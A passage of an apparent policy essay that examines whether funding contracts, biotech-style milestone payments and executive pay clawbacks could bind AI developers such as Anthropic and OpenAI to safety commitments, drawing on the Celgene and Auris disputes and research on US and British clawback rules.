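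Anthropic has similar arrangements with the companies that supply its computing power. In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion immediately, at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets (Bloomberg, *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic filed the contracts in October, before its stock market listing. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) found that the targets concern revenue, but that Anthropic had blacked out the figures.

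A revenue target can discourage a developer from keeping a safety promise. Suppose Anthropic is close to a target that would release $5 billion, and delaying a model for two months of extra tests would make it miss the deadline. The delay would cost Anthropic two months of the model's sales, plus any advantage the $5 billion had over its next best source of money. The target therefore increases the gain from breaking the promise, so a safety condition would have to put more money at stake to satisfy the incentive condition.

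Google has another way to invest that doesn't depend on those targets. Under a March 2026 agreement, it may buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic shares at the price set for the listing, and any purchase reduces the amount left under a linked financing agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). As of 10 November, nine days before Anthropic went public, the filing recorded no purchase, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

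Amazon announced in April that it would invest $5 billion in Anthropic at once and up to $20 billion more "tied to certain commercial milestones". *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a facility that becomes available as Amazon itself delivers computing capacity. It would expire in May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's listing. Anthropic can therefore draw money as it receives the chips it will need to pay for. It has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036. The arrangement gives Amazon little hold over Anthropic's conduct, because Amazon is the party that has to meet the condition.

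Amazon had invested $5 billion of the $20 billion by 30 June 2026, EconoTimes reports. It invested the money in Anthropic's May funding round, which included $15 billion that cloud companies had already committed, according to the Singaporean state investor GIC (2026).

In March 2026, the chip designer Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the rent on its chips. Anthropic can use the notes only to pay that rent. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, but 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". On $1 billion of notes, the higher rate costs about $40 million more in the first year.

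If the period begins when Anthropic breaks an obligation, as its name suggests, Broadcom can keep financing Anthropic during a breach while charging it more. Broadcom may be more willing to do that than to cut off the money, because a lender does not want to bankrupt a company that owes it billions. But the higher charge is a much smaller penalty than losing the financing, so it would deter only a breach that gained Anthropic little.

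Anthropic's share structure includes something close to a reversion clause. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), employees will receive a special class of shares that carries votes on a few matters and no right to profits. An employee who leaves for a competitor loses those shares, which means losing a small amount of control over the company but no income.

### Microsoft's clause on artificial general intelligence

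Microsoft's earlier contract with OpenAI went further than these commercial conditions by making Microsoft's rights depend on what an AI system could do. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI could therefore limit Microsoft's rights by judging its own product against a term that experts define differently.

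In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep receiving its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI.

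The panel is a precedent for safety conditions, many of which would also depend on disputed judgements about what a model can do. Two large companies with a lot of money at stake preferred outside experts to a decision by one side. However, the panel would start work only after OpenAI declared AGI. That is reasonable when OpenAI gains from the declaration, but a developer usually gains by staying silent when its model crosses a safety threshold, which was the worry that Williams and Freund reported about Anthropic's old policy. A safety panel would need the power to open an inquiry itself, and access to the model and the test results.

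GeekWire reported that an AGI clause was still part of the deal in February 2026. The April renegotiation ended Microsoft's near-exclusive control over OpenAI's cloud computing, according to 张. The October 2025 terms are therefore a better guide to how companies can draft such a clause than to what Microsoft and OpenAI owe each other now.

### Is any of the money tied to safety?

None of the terms disclosed for these deals makes a payment depend on safety. The table sets out what each funder's money depends on.

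| Funder and developer | Money affected | Disclosed condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors of October 2024, OpenAI | $6.6bn | Investors could reportedly withdraw if OpenAI did not become for-profit | OpenAI recapitalised in October 2025 and the non-profit kept control |
| SoftBank, OpenAI (2025) | $20bn of a $30bn closing | Recapitalisation by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some cases | Paid in December 2025 |
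| SoftBank, OpenAI (2026) | $30bn | Set dates, possibly earlier if OpenAI lists | Second $10bn paid in July 2026 |
| Amazon, OpenAI | $35bn | Undisclosed milestone or a listing, with a right to buy early | Paid by 31 July 2026, with no reason given |
| Google, Anthropic | $30bn | Revenue targets, figures undisclosed | No payment disclosed by early November 2026 |
| Amazon, Anthropic | $20bn | Amazon's delivery of computing capacity | $5bn invested by 30 June 2026 |
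| Broadcom, Anthropic | $42bn of notes | Chip rent falling due, with higher interest in a Breach Period | Agreement took effect in March 2026 |

The redactions limit how much anyone can conclude from this. US securities rules let a company leave out contract terms that it treats as private or confidential and that are not material, meaning not important to investors' decisions. Amazon used this rule to black out the milestone that could force it to pay $35 billion, so a safety condition on billions of dollars could be hidden the same way. It also blacked out the definitions of a Specified Event and a Material Breach. Any of these redacted terms could mention a safety incident.

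A safety violation could also affect funding indirectly. Share purchase agreements commonly include a statement that the company is obeying the law. If OpenAI's agreement with Amazon had one, a serious violation of California's SB 53 might have made the statement false and allowed Amazon to withhold payment, but only if the violation was damaging enough to count as a Material Adverse Effect. The fine alone would be small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the statement would probably matter only after a scandal or an accident.

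Contract terms may be the main formal way for some of Anthropic's largest backers to influence safety. Anthropic says its non-voting shares belong mostly to strategic business partners. The stock Amazon recently bought was also non-voting. These investors can't use those shares to vote out directors who weaken a safety policy, but they can refuse to sign a funding agreement that omits the policy.

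## What do biotech milestone deals show?

For decades, drug companies have made large payments depend on technical results, and economists and courts have had far more to study in their contracts than in the redacted agreements of OpenAI and Anthropic. A small biotechnology firm often has a promising compound but can't afford to test it on thousands of patients. A large pharmaceutical company can pay for the trials but doesn't know whether the compound works. Paying in stages lets them make a deal without first agreeing on what the compound is worth.

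### How a drug deal pays out

A typical alliance combines an upfront payment, research funding, milestone payments and royalties, according to The Business of Biotechnology. In an invented example, a pharmaceutical company pays a biotech firm $40 million on signing. It pays another $20 million when the drug enters a phase II trial, which tests it on a small group of patients, and $60 million when the drug enters a larger phase III trial. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug, the company pays another $200 million and then 10% of sales. If the drug fails in phase III, the biotech firm keeps $120 million and gets nothing more.

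The paying company often has the right to terminate the alliance, which gives it the same option to abandon a project that venture capitalists get from staging. Termination rights also help when a contract can't specify the research in advance. A biotech firm with several projects might spend the funder's money on one in which the funder has no share. If the contract specifies the work, the funder can sue when the firm departs from it. Otherwise the funder can reserve the right to end the alliance and take the rights to the project, so that researchers who neglect it risk losing it. In biotech contracts, such clauses are broadly more common where the parties could not specify the research. Much AI safety research is just as hard to specify, so similar clauses might help there, though a funder could abuse a broad right to terminate.

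When a large company buys or licenses a drug, it usually runs the trials and applies for approval itself, and it also owes the milestone payments. The seller therefore asks it to promise "commercially reasonable efforts". The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that an inward-facing clause measures those efforts against the buyer's usual practice with its own products, while an outward-facing clause compares the buyer with similar companies. Courts have seldom interpreted either kind, because the parties often settle in private.

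These deals work largely because the FDA decides whether the central milestone has been met. The agency has no stake in the contract, it examines the trial data, and anyone can check when it approved a drug. The company also has to seek approval in order to sell the drug. When buyers and sellers have gone to court over billions of dollars in milestone payments, they have argued about how hard the buyer tried to meet the milestones, not about whether the FDA had approved the drug.

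### Who gets control

The contract also has to settle who makes decisions during the project, such as who manages the trials. In *The Control of Technology Alliances*, Lerner and Merges (1998) carried out three case studies and then analysed 200 biotech contracts, which divided up as many as 25 control rights. They were testing a theory by the economists Aghion and Tirole, who predicted that the parties would give control to whoever could add the most value with it, as long as the research firm had enough money. A research firm short of money may have to give up rights that it would have used better than its partner.

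As the theory predicted, research firms with more financial resources kept more control rights in their contracts, but the evidence on whether the stage of the project mattered was ambiguous. The link with financial resources is a correlation, and a firm with more money may also have a better drug, which would strengthen its bargaining position anyway.

Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003) found in *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* that when biotech firms had trouble raising money on the stock market, they were more likely to give most of the control of an alliance to the larger partner. Those alliances were less successful than others, and the parties were more likely to renegotiate them if the market later improved.

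A funder could probably get a safety condition most easily from an AI developer that was short of cash. But the condition might not last, because the developer would press to remove it once other investors were willing to invest. By then, the developer might also be close to releasing a valuable model, which is when the condition would matter most.

### How often the milestones are paid

SRS Acquiom, a company that represents the sellers of private businesses after a sale, regularly publishes figures on milestone payments. Its study of life science acquisitions (SRS Acquiom, 2023) found disputes in 28% of deals with earnouts, which are payments that depend on results after the sale. The parties had renegotiated 56% of the disputed deals, or about 16% of all deals with earnouts.

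A newer study covers 466 acquisitions, of which 342 included an earnout and 242 had at least one milestone due by mid-2025 (Wallen, 2025, *2025 Life Sciences M&A Earnout Achievement*). In the study, drug companies had 609 milestones due. They achieved 136 (22%) and missed 443 (73%), while 30 were pending (Fierce Biotech, *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise*).

The proportions in dollars are similar. Buyers paid $6.5 billion of the $34.8 billion due, or 19%, according to BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008*. Missed milestones were worth about $62 million on average and achieved ones about $48 million. Late-stage trials account for much of the loss, with $12.1 billion in missed payments and $1.5 billion paid.

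The data come from deals in which SRS Acquiom worked for the sellers, so they are not a random sample. The company also sells help with collecting earnouts, which gives it a commercial reason to stress how hard they are to collect. But payouts were low outside the life sciences too, where SRS Acquiom (2026) found that 59% of deals with an earnout had paid something, but sellers had received only 21% of the maximum amount.

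Most drug milestones probably fail because the drug fails or takes longer than the parties hoped. Tying payment to scientific success is a sensible way to share risk, but it makes the money a weak incentive. Suppose a $10 billion tranche depends on a breakthrough in safety research, and the developer has a 22% chance of achieving it with a serious effort and a 2% chance without one. A serious effort then raises the developer's expected payment by only $2 billion. If the tranche were tied instead to running an agreed set of tests, which the developer could almost certainly complete, nearly the whole $10 billion would depend on its effort.

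### Do companies manipulate the trials?

A company whose future depends on one trial has a strong motive to make the result look better than it is. Approval usually requires a statistically significant result, meaning one that would occur less than 5% of the time if the drug had no effect. If companies were nudging borderline results past this threshold, unusually many results should fall just beyond it.

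Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for such a cluster in about 7,600 phase II and phase III results from the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They found none, although earlier studies had found clusters in academic journals. However, the number of phase III results from smaller companies jumped at the threshold and stayed unusually high beyond it. This suggests that some of these companies were leaving out disappointing results rather than adjusting borderline ones. Secondary outcomes, which matter much less for approval, showed no such jump.

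Phase III results were also significant much more often than phase II results. In company-sponsored trials, the share of significant results rose from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III. At least part of this rise is innocent, because companies stop testing drugs that do badly in phase II. To estimate how much of the rise this explained, Adda and colleagues matched phase II and phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how likely a company was to continue after a given phase II result, and used this to predict the share of significant results in phase III.

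For the ten largest companies, the predicted share was 65% and the actual share was 68%, according to Medical Xpress (2020), a difference small enough to be due to chance. For smaller companies, the figures were 57% and 76%. Smaller companies may have more to gain from misreporting a result and less reputation to lose if someone finds out. But the prediction assumes that a drug will do about as well in phase III as a similar one did in phase II, so some of the gap could come from companies knowing more about their drugs than the registry shows.

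In a VoxEU article, the researchers called their results "overall reassuring" about registered trials, and Ottaviani credits the registration process for the transparency. Their evidence on contracts is indirect, because they studied the overall incentives of drug approval and did not isolate milestone payments. It still suggests that even large sums need not lead to widespread manipulation when outsiders can see which trials a company has started and what it set out to measure.

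A safety contract could copy this by requiring the developer to register its tests before running them and report every result. The rule would matter even more for AI, because a developer might be able to run the same automated test many times in a day, with slightly different settings, and report only the best result. A phase III trial is hard to hide because it can take years and involves hospitals and patients.

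### Celgene: 36 days late

A milestone can also go wrong when the company that owes the money controls the work. Bristol-Myers Squibb bought its competitor Celgene in 2019 for $74 billion, according to The Pharma Letter. For each Celgene share, investors received one Bristol-Myers share, $50 in cash and a contingent value right, a security that pays its holder if a specified event happens by a set date.

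The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, described the terms in *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026). Bristol-Myers would pay $9 per right if the FDA approved three Celgene drugs by their deadlines, and nothing if any approval was late. The company promised to use "Diligent Efforts" to get the approvals in time.

Two of the drugs had a deadline of 31 December 2020. The FDA approved one of them, the cancer treatment Breyanzi, on 5 February 2021. The 36-day delay cost the holders about $6.4 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Bristol Myers Beats $6.4 Billion Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug* (2024). The holders accuse Bristol-Myers of deliberately taking too long to send the FDA important information and to prepare its factories for inspection. The Pharma Letter reports the other explanation, that the pandemic slowed the regulatory process. No court has yet decided which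 explanation is right.

Because the payment was all-or-nothing, a delay of a few weeks in late December could save Bristol-Myers $6.4 billion and lose it only a few weeks' sales of one drug. If the payment had instead fallen by 10 cents per right for each day of delay, the holders would have received $5.40 per right. Each extra day would have saved Bristol-Myers about $71 million, giving it much less reason to delay and the holders less reason to suspect it of delaying.

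The holders then spent years establishing who could sue. The contract required a trustee to bring any claim on their behalf. Shortly before the deadline, investors holding a majority of the rights replaced the original trustee with UMB Bank, which sued in June 2021. More than two years into the case, Bristol-Myers argued that the appointment was invalid because the contract gave the vote to registered holders. The investors held their rights through brokers, and the registered holder of nearly all the rights was a nominee company. The trial judge agreed with Bristol-Myers and dismissed the case in September 2024.

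The Second Circuit revived the case in August 2026, partly because Bristol-Myers had accepted UMB's appointment and announced it to the holders. Dunleavy (2026), in *It's BMS vs. Celgene investors once more after US appeals court revives*, describes the central accusation as deliberately delaying the drug's approval. The case returned to the trial court more than five years after it began.

Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Curbs Investor $6.4 Billion Payout Suit on Appeal* (2025) reports that investors who sued for securities fraud lost on appeal in 2025 because they had not adequately alleged that Bristol-Myers intended to mislead them. A former Celgene shareholder who sued individually had no right to enforce the contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Shuts Down Lawsuit Over Celgene Investor Rights* (2026). However, Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene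 Deal Payout Suit* (2025) reports that a judge let UMB proceed with a claim, in its second lawsuit, that Bristol-Myers acted in bad faith by removing the rights from the stock exchange.

A safety condition would raise the same question of who can enforce it, because most of the people it is meant to protect would not be parties to the contract.

Companies have kept using these securities despite the dispute. The number of public deals that used them rose from 7 in 2024 to 27 in 2025, according to figures from Deal Point Data that Mondaq published. When Eli Lilly bought Adverum, contingent payments made up about 71% of the maximum price. Buyers and sellers evidently find the securities useful for settling disagreements about what a drug is worth.

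### Auris: a court measures effort

Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, had a much clearer result. Johnson & Johnson was developing its own robot, Verb, which had fallen behind schedule. In 2019 it paid $3.4 billion for Auris and promised up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's products reached ten milestones.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026) describes the contract. Eight of the ten milestones required 510(k) clearance, which the FDA gives to devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The other two were sales targets. For the eight clearances, Johnson & Johnson had to make the same effort it usually made for its own "priority medical device products". It also promised not to act with the intention of avoiding the payments, and not to consider their cost when making decisions.

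Within days of completing its purchase of Auris, Johnson & Johnson set up a contest between Verb and iPlatform, Auris's main robot. More than 80 Auris employees stopped their planned work to get an early prototype ready for seven difficult operations. iPlatform won, but Johnson & Johnson decided to combine the two projects anyway, despite an internal forecast that this would cause a year's delay. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot had a lower value than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the figures improved once he considered what would happen to the contingent payment.

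In April 2020 the company reduced the expected value of all the milestones to zero, which added about $984 million to its results for the quarter. It abandoned iPlatform by the end of 2021 and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

Auris's former shareholders sued, and in September 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery awarded them over $1 billion (*Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, 2024). The judge compared iPlatform with Velys, an orthopaedic robot and the only comparable priority device Johnson & Johnson had identified. Unlike iPlatform, Velys had not had to compete for survival or absorb another team's technology. To calculate the damages, the judge multiplied the value of each missed iPlatform milestone by the chance of success the parties had expected when they made the deal. The first milestone was worth $400 million and had a 75% chance, which came to $300 million. Five more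 were worth $150 million each and had an 80% chance, which came to $600 million in total.

The judge also found fraud. Johnson & Johnson's chief executive had described another milestone, worth $100 million, as almost certain. He did not mention that a patient had died in a related study or that the FDA was investigating.

#### The appeal

After the deal, the FDA decided that new robots like iPlatform could no longer get their first clearance through 510(k) and would have to use De Novo, a route for devices with no close equivalent on the market. The trial judge held that Johnson & Johnson had an implied duty to take this route, because the parties had not foreseen the change and it made little difference to the work.

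In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. The contract named 510(k) in every regulatory milestone, and two sophisticated companies could have foreseen that the FDA might require something else. The court therefore overturned the award for the first milestone, which was $300 million of the damages, according to *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein). It upheld the rest. Once iPlatform had its first clearance by the new route, later versions could still have used 510(k), so Johnson & Johnson was still bound to pursue those milestones. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders.

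So $300 million depended on which procedure the contract named. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) reports advice that future contracts should allow for the possibility that a regulator will replace or change the approval they name. AI safety tests go out of date much faster than FDA procedures, as Anthropic found when its models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge. A safety condition that names a test should therefore also name someone who can replace that test.

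#### What the efforts clause achieved

The comparison with a priority product is worth copying. A funder could require a developer to give its safety tests the same priority for staff and computing power as its most important commercial model. In a dispute, the developer's own records would then supply much of the evidence, as Johnson & Johnson's records did in the case against it.

The developer would probably ask for exceptions. Johnson & Johnson's contract let it consider ten factors, including safety, competition and expected profit, and the company argued that these justified everything it had done. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the factors let the company choose between reasonable ways of reaching the milestones, but not take steps that would predictably prevent it from reaching them. Johnson & Johnson won on Auris's other robot, Monarch. It had spent time trying to persuade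 the FDA that another clinical trial was unnecessary, failed, and missed the deadline. The trial judge considered this a flawed but reasonable attempt.

A court can therefore use an efforts clause to distinguish an honest mistake from sabotage, but the process is slow and expensive. The two sides produced more than 1.5 million documents and spent 78 days questioning witnesses before a ten-day trial. The final judgment came more than five years after the shareholders sued.

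In both the Celgene and Auris deals, the buyer did the work and saved money if the work failed. An AI developer would normally do the work and receive the money, so it would want to meet the condition, honestly or otherwise. The funder would therefore have to worry more about manipulation than about sabotage. But if the funder controlled something the developer needed, such as the choice of auditor or the computing power for the tests, it could save money by making the developer miss the condition.

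### Where AI safety differs

A drug company cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it, so a milestone payment can be tied to that approval. No AI regulator makes an equivalent decision. The laws in California and the European Union let developers set many of the safety thresholds, so a funder would have to appoint and pay someone to judge whether a milestone had been met. The expert panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on to verify AGI is a partial precedent. But the FDA can check whether patients who took a drug did better than those who did not, while a safety panel would have no agreed standard to apply, because experts still disagree about which tests would show that a powerful AI model is safe.

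AI development also moves too quickly for this kind of litigation. The Auris milestones had deadlines between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024, and the dispute lasted until 2026. Anthropic changed its safety policy several times in less than two years. A judgment five years after a breach might still deter a developer that expected to pay it, but it would come long after the release the funder wanted to prevent. A safety contract would need an expert who could rule within days or weeks, and an escrow account to hold the money until then.

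The most important difference is that a safety milestone may require a developer not to release its product. Drug approval brings the milestone payment and the right to start selling, so the company would want approval even without the payment. A developer that delays a model has to give up sales to earn the payment.

In one respect, a delay in releasing a model is easier to contract for than a drug approval. Drug companies miss most milestones, often for reasons that no amount of effort could change, but an AI developer can always choose not to release a model. The developer therefore has less reason to discount the payment for the risk of not earning it.

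A drug approval happens once, but a delay has to continue, so the funder should pay for each month of delay or hold the money until the delay ends. The contract also has to define a release, because a developer could keep a model from the public while giving it to a few large customers or using it internally to build the next one. If the contract mentioned only a public release, the Auris ruling suggests that a Delaware court would not extend the restriction to those uses, because the parties could have foreseen them.

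## What do executive pay clawbacks show?

Losing a tranche of funding hurts a company, but the few people who decide whether to release a model early may barely notice the loss. A pay clawback puts their own money at risk. Companies listed on the main US stock exchanges must now have a clawback policy, and British banks have worked under stricter rules for about a decade, so there is some evidence on how executives respond.

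### The American rules

Congress created the first federal clawback in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 304 lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, recover bonuses and share awards from a chief executive or chief financial officer whose company has to restate (correct) its published accounts because of misconduct. Companies restated their accounts hundreds of times a year, but the SEC rarely used the power. *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) reports that the SEC first pursued an executive whom it didn't accuse of any other violation in July 2009. By September 2011, only five such cases had succeeded. The SEC had limited staff, and the law was unclear about whether the executive had to have taken part in the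 misconduct.

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to write a stronger rule. The SEC did not finalise it until October 2022. Rule 10D-1 requires each listed company to recover the money itself. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq gave companies until 1 December 2023 to adopt a clawback policy or risk delisting, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Approves NYSE and Nasdaq Listing Standards* (2023).

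A restatement of a company's accounts triggers a clawback, whether the error was large or small. The company must then recover any incentive pay from the previous three years that executives would not have earned on the corrected figures (National Law Review, *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule*, 2026). In a hypothetical case, a company pays its chief executive a $3 million bonus for a year in which it reported $1 billion of profit. Two years later it finds that it recorded some sales too early, and that the correct profit would have earned a bonus of only $2 million. The company must recover the other $1 million, even if the chief executive did not know the accounts were wrong.

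The rule covers current and former executive officers. Forvis (2022) lists these as the president, the principal financial and accounting officers, the vice presidents in charge of main divisions, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. Some of them will have had nothing to do with the error. According to Cooley PubCo's *SEC adopts clawback rules* (2022), the SEC accepted this because the aim was to recover money the company had paid by mistake, regardless of who was at fault.

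A safety failure usually does not make a company's accounts wrong. Suppose a developer releases a model without finishing its promised tests, and criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network. The developer may lose customers and pay damages, but it records those losses when they arise, and the revenue it reported earlier was real. It has nothing to restate, so Rule 10D-1 does not apply. The rule would apply only if the developer had also misreported the consequences, for example by leaving out a liability it already knew about. A rule like 10D-1 would not have recovered the roughly $62 million in stock and pension benefits that Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, left with in December 2019, after two crashes of the 737 Max had killed 346 people.

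To cover safety, the rule would need a new trigger, and it would also have to state in advance the sum to be recovered or a formula for it. After a restatement, the company can recalculate each bonus from the corrected figures and recover the difference, but nobody can calculate what an executive would have earned if a model had been safer.

The SEC has looked again at Rule 10D-1, its clawback rule, but has not proposed to change it. Clawbacks came up for possible reconsideration at its 2025 roundtable on executive pay, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026). On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed a broad reform of what companies must publish about pay. The proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would rewrite the requirements for reporting clawbacks but does not list Rule 10D-1 among the rules to amend.

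The reform would still make pay harder for outsiders to track. Most companies would have to report pay for only the chief executive and chief financial officer, instead of for five or more people, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). If the SEC adopts the proposal in 2027, most companies will first have to use the new format in 2029.

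### Deferral and malus at British banks

British regulators wrote their bonus rules after the 2008 financial crisis, in which bankers had collected bonuses on loans that later failed. A large bank must defer at least 40% of a senior banker's bonus, and 60% of the largest ones, and must pay much of it in shares or similar instruments. Before the deferred part is paid, the bank can reduce or cancel it, which is called malus. After paying, it can claw the bonus back for at least seven years from the date of the award, or up to ten for senior managers if an investigation is still open.

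The triggers are much broader than in the United States, and none requires a restatement. A bank must be prepared to cut or recover pay if it has reasonable evidence that the employee misbehaved or made a serious error, or if the bank or the employee's unit suffers a material failure of risk management. Malus also applies after a sharp fall in financial performance. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be a clause that cancelled deferred pay after a material failure to follow the developer's safety framework.

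"Material failure" is a vague term, and the bank's own directors apply it first. But a supervisor can question their decision, fine the bank or remove its managers. No regulator supervises AI developers that closely, so if a developer copied the British clause, its directors would have more freedom to decide whether a failure was material, even though their colleagues' pay would depend on the decision.

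Deferral is also unpopular with employers, who argue that it makes recruitment harder. In October 2025 the regulators cut the deferral period for the most senior bankers to four years and let banks start paying part of the money after one year. AI developers compete for a small number of researchers and executives, so they would probably resist long deferral too unless their competitors accepted the same terms.

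### Do executives behave differently?

Before Rule 10D-1, hundreds of American companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily. Chan, Chen and colleagues compared 343 companies that had done so by 2009 with 1,840 that had not, excluding financial firms. The adopters later restated 11.9% of their annual results from before adoption and 1.3% of those from after it.

Most of that fall probably had other causes. Restatements were becoming rarer anyway, and errors took about 15 months on average to discover, so some mistakes in recent accounts had yet to surface. The researchers therefore matched 254 adopters with similar companies that never adopted. The likelihood of a restatement fell by about 6 percentage points at the companies without clawbacks, and by about 6 points more at the adopters. The result held when they dropped the final year to allow more time for errors to come to light. *Does Voluntary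 Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin, 2013) also found that misstatements fell after adoption and that investors treated reported earnings as more informative.

Selection could bias both studies because the companies chose whether to adopt clawbacks. Managers with honest accounts have little to fear from a clawback and might accept one to reassure investors, so a clawback could be a sign of good reporting rather than its cause. But before adoption, adopters' records were no better than other companies' and may have been slightly worse.

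Companies that had recently restated their accounts were more likely to adopt clawbacks, as were those with more independent boards. After an embarrassing restatement, a board may hire a new finance chief, replace the auditor and adopt a clawback in the same year. Matching on past restatements helps, but it can't fully separate the effect of the clawback from the effect of the board's decision to be stricter.

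Fewer restatements do not necessarily mean better accounts, either. Diane Denis, who commented on the 2012 paper, pointed out that executives who would lose money after a restatement have a reason to avoid making one, and that auditors might check a company with a clawback less carefully. Auditors did charge companies that adopted clawbacks lower fees and finish their reports sooner, which may be because they checked less or because they had fewer concerns about the accounts.

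Denis's first point resembles the worry that Anthropic's old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. If a developer's own report of a breach triggered a clawback, its executives would also have a personal reason not to report breaches.

#### Moving the manipulation elsewhere

Executives can raise a year's profit by changing the accounting, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or by changing the business, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An auditor may object to the accounting change, and it may lead to a restatement and a clawback, but cutting research is legal and does not lead to a restatement or a clawback.

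Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, tested whether clawbacks push executives to raise profits through real changes, such as spending cuts, instead of accounting choices. They matched 236 adopters with 236 similar companies without clawbacks and estimated how far each company's accounting and spending departed from what was normal in its industry. Among companies whose accounting choices were raising their profits, such accounting fell by about 2% of total assets after adoption, relative to the companies without clawbacks. But the measure of real changes rose by 3.8% of assets across the adopters, mostly from lower spending on research, advertising and administration.

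Total manipulation did not fall, and may have risen slightly. The switch was concentrated in fast-growing companies and in those whose shareholders traded often, where executives were under the most pressure to hit quarterly targets. Adopters that made real changes became more profitable, but the gain had disappeared after three years.

The estimates depend on a model of normal spending, and some of the cuts may have been good management. The pattern is still a warning for AI developers, which are growing quickly and face heavy competition. If executives lose pay when a model fails a named test, they may move staff onto that test from safety research that no contract covers. According to CFO's *Will the SEC ever finalize section 954, the clawbacks rule*, a later study found that managers at companies with clawbacks also pushed down the tax rates their companies paid, which increases profit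 without any misstatement.

#### When everyone has to adopt

A compulsory rule removes much of the selection problem. Dambra, Pawliczek and Schonberger compared US companies that had to adopt a clawback under Rule 10D-1 with those that already had one, using data from 2019 to 2024. The newly covered companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their results faster, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025). Their share prices rose by 1% to 2% around the SEC's main announcements about the rule.

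Audit fees rose after the new rule, whereas they had fallen after voluntary adoption, and the rise is easier to interpret as real effort. But the working paper mostly measures what companies spent on accuracy, and it will take years to learn whether they misreported less. The comparison group, companies that already had voluntary clawbacks, was also imperfect, because most of their policies applied only after misconduct and the new rule made those stricter too.

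The same study found that chief executives' pay did not rise, contrary to the common objection that executives will demand more pay in return for the risk of losing it. Richter (2025), in *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting*, adds that some companies tied more of chief executives' pay to performance. The evidence on voluntary adoption is less reassuring but weaker. Aanen, in a student thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, found that total pay rose after companies adopted clawbacks, mainly through pay that did not depend on performance.

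A rise in fixed pay would make a clawback more expensive for shareholders, but not necessarily useless. An executive with a $10 million bonus at risk still has $10 million to lose if the company adds $1 million to their salary. The deterrent weakens only if the company moves money from the bonus to the salary, which the clawback does not cover.

### How much money comes back

Companies have recovered very little under Rule 10D-1. According to National Law Review, 289 companies disclosed an accounting correction in 2024, and two of them invoked their clawback policies. In 2025 there were 235 corrections and eight clawbacks, and four more companies were still undecided when they reported. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026) describes a survey that found 19 companies had concluded they needed to recover pay. Together they had recovered $9.8 million, with a median of $193,000. Two companies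 waived repayment, one because it could not contact its former executives.

One legitimate reason for the low numbers is that many corrections are too small to change anyone's bonus, or affect a figure that the bonus did not depend on. But some companies may not be checking whether they need to recover pay. According to Cooley PubCo (2024), only 29 (14%) of the 205 companies that had reported corrections by August 2024 said they had checked, and companies with similar errors reached different conclusions about whether to check. The share that reported checking rose to 38% in 2025.

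The sums recovered can be small. In one of the best-known cases, the department store chain Macy's recovered $600,000 in bonuses after finding that it had misclassified more than $150 million of delivery costs over three years. Macy's blamed a single employee in its accounts department, so the case also involved executives repaying money for someone else's error.

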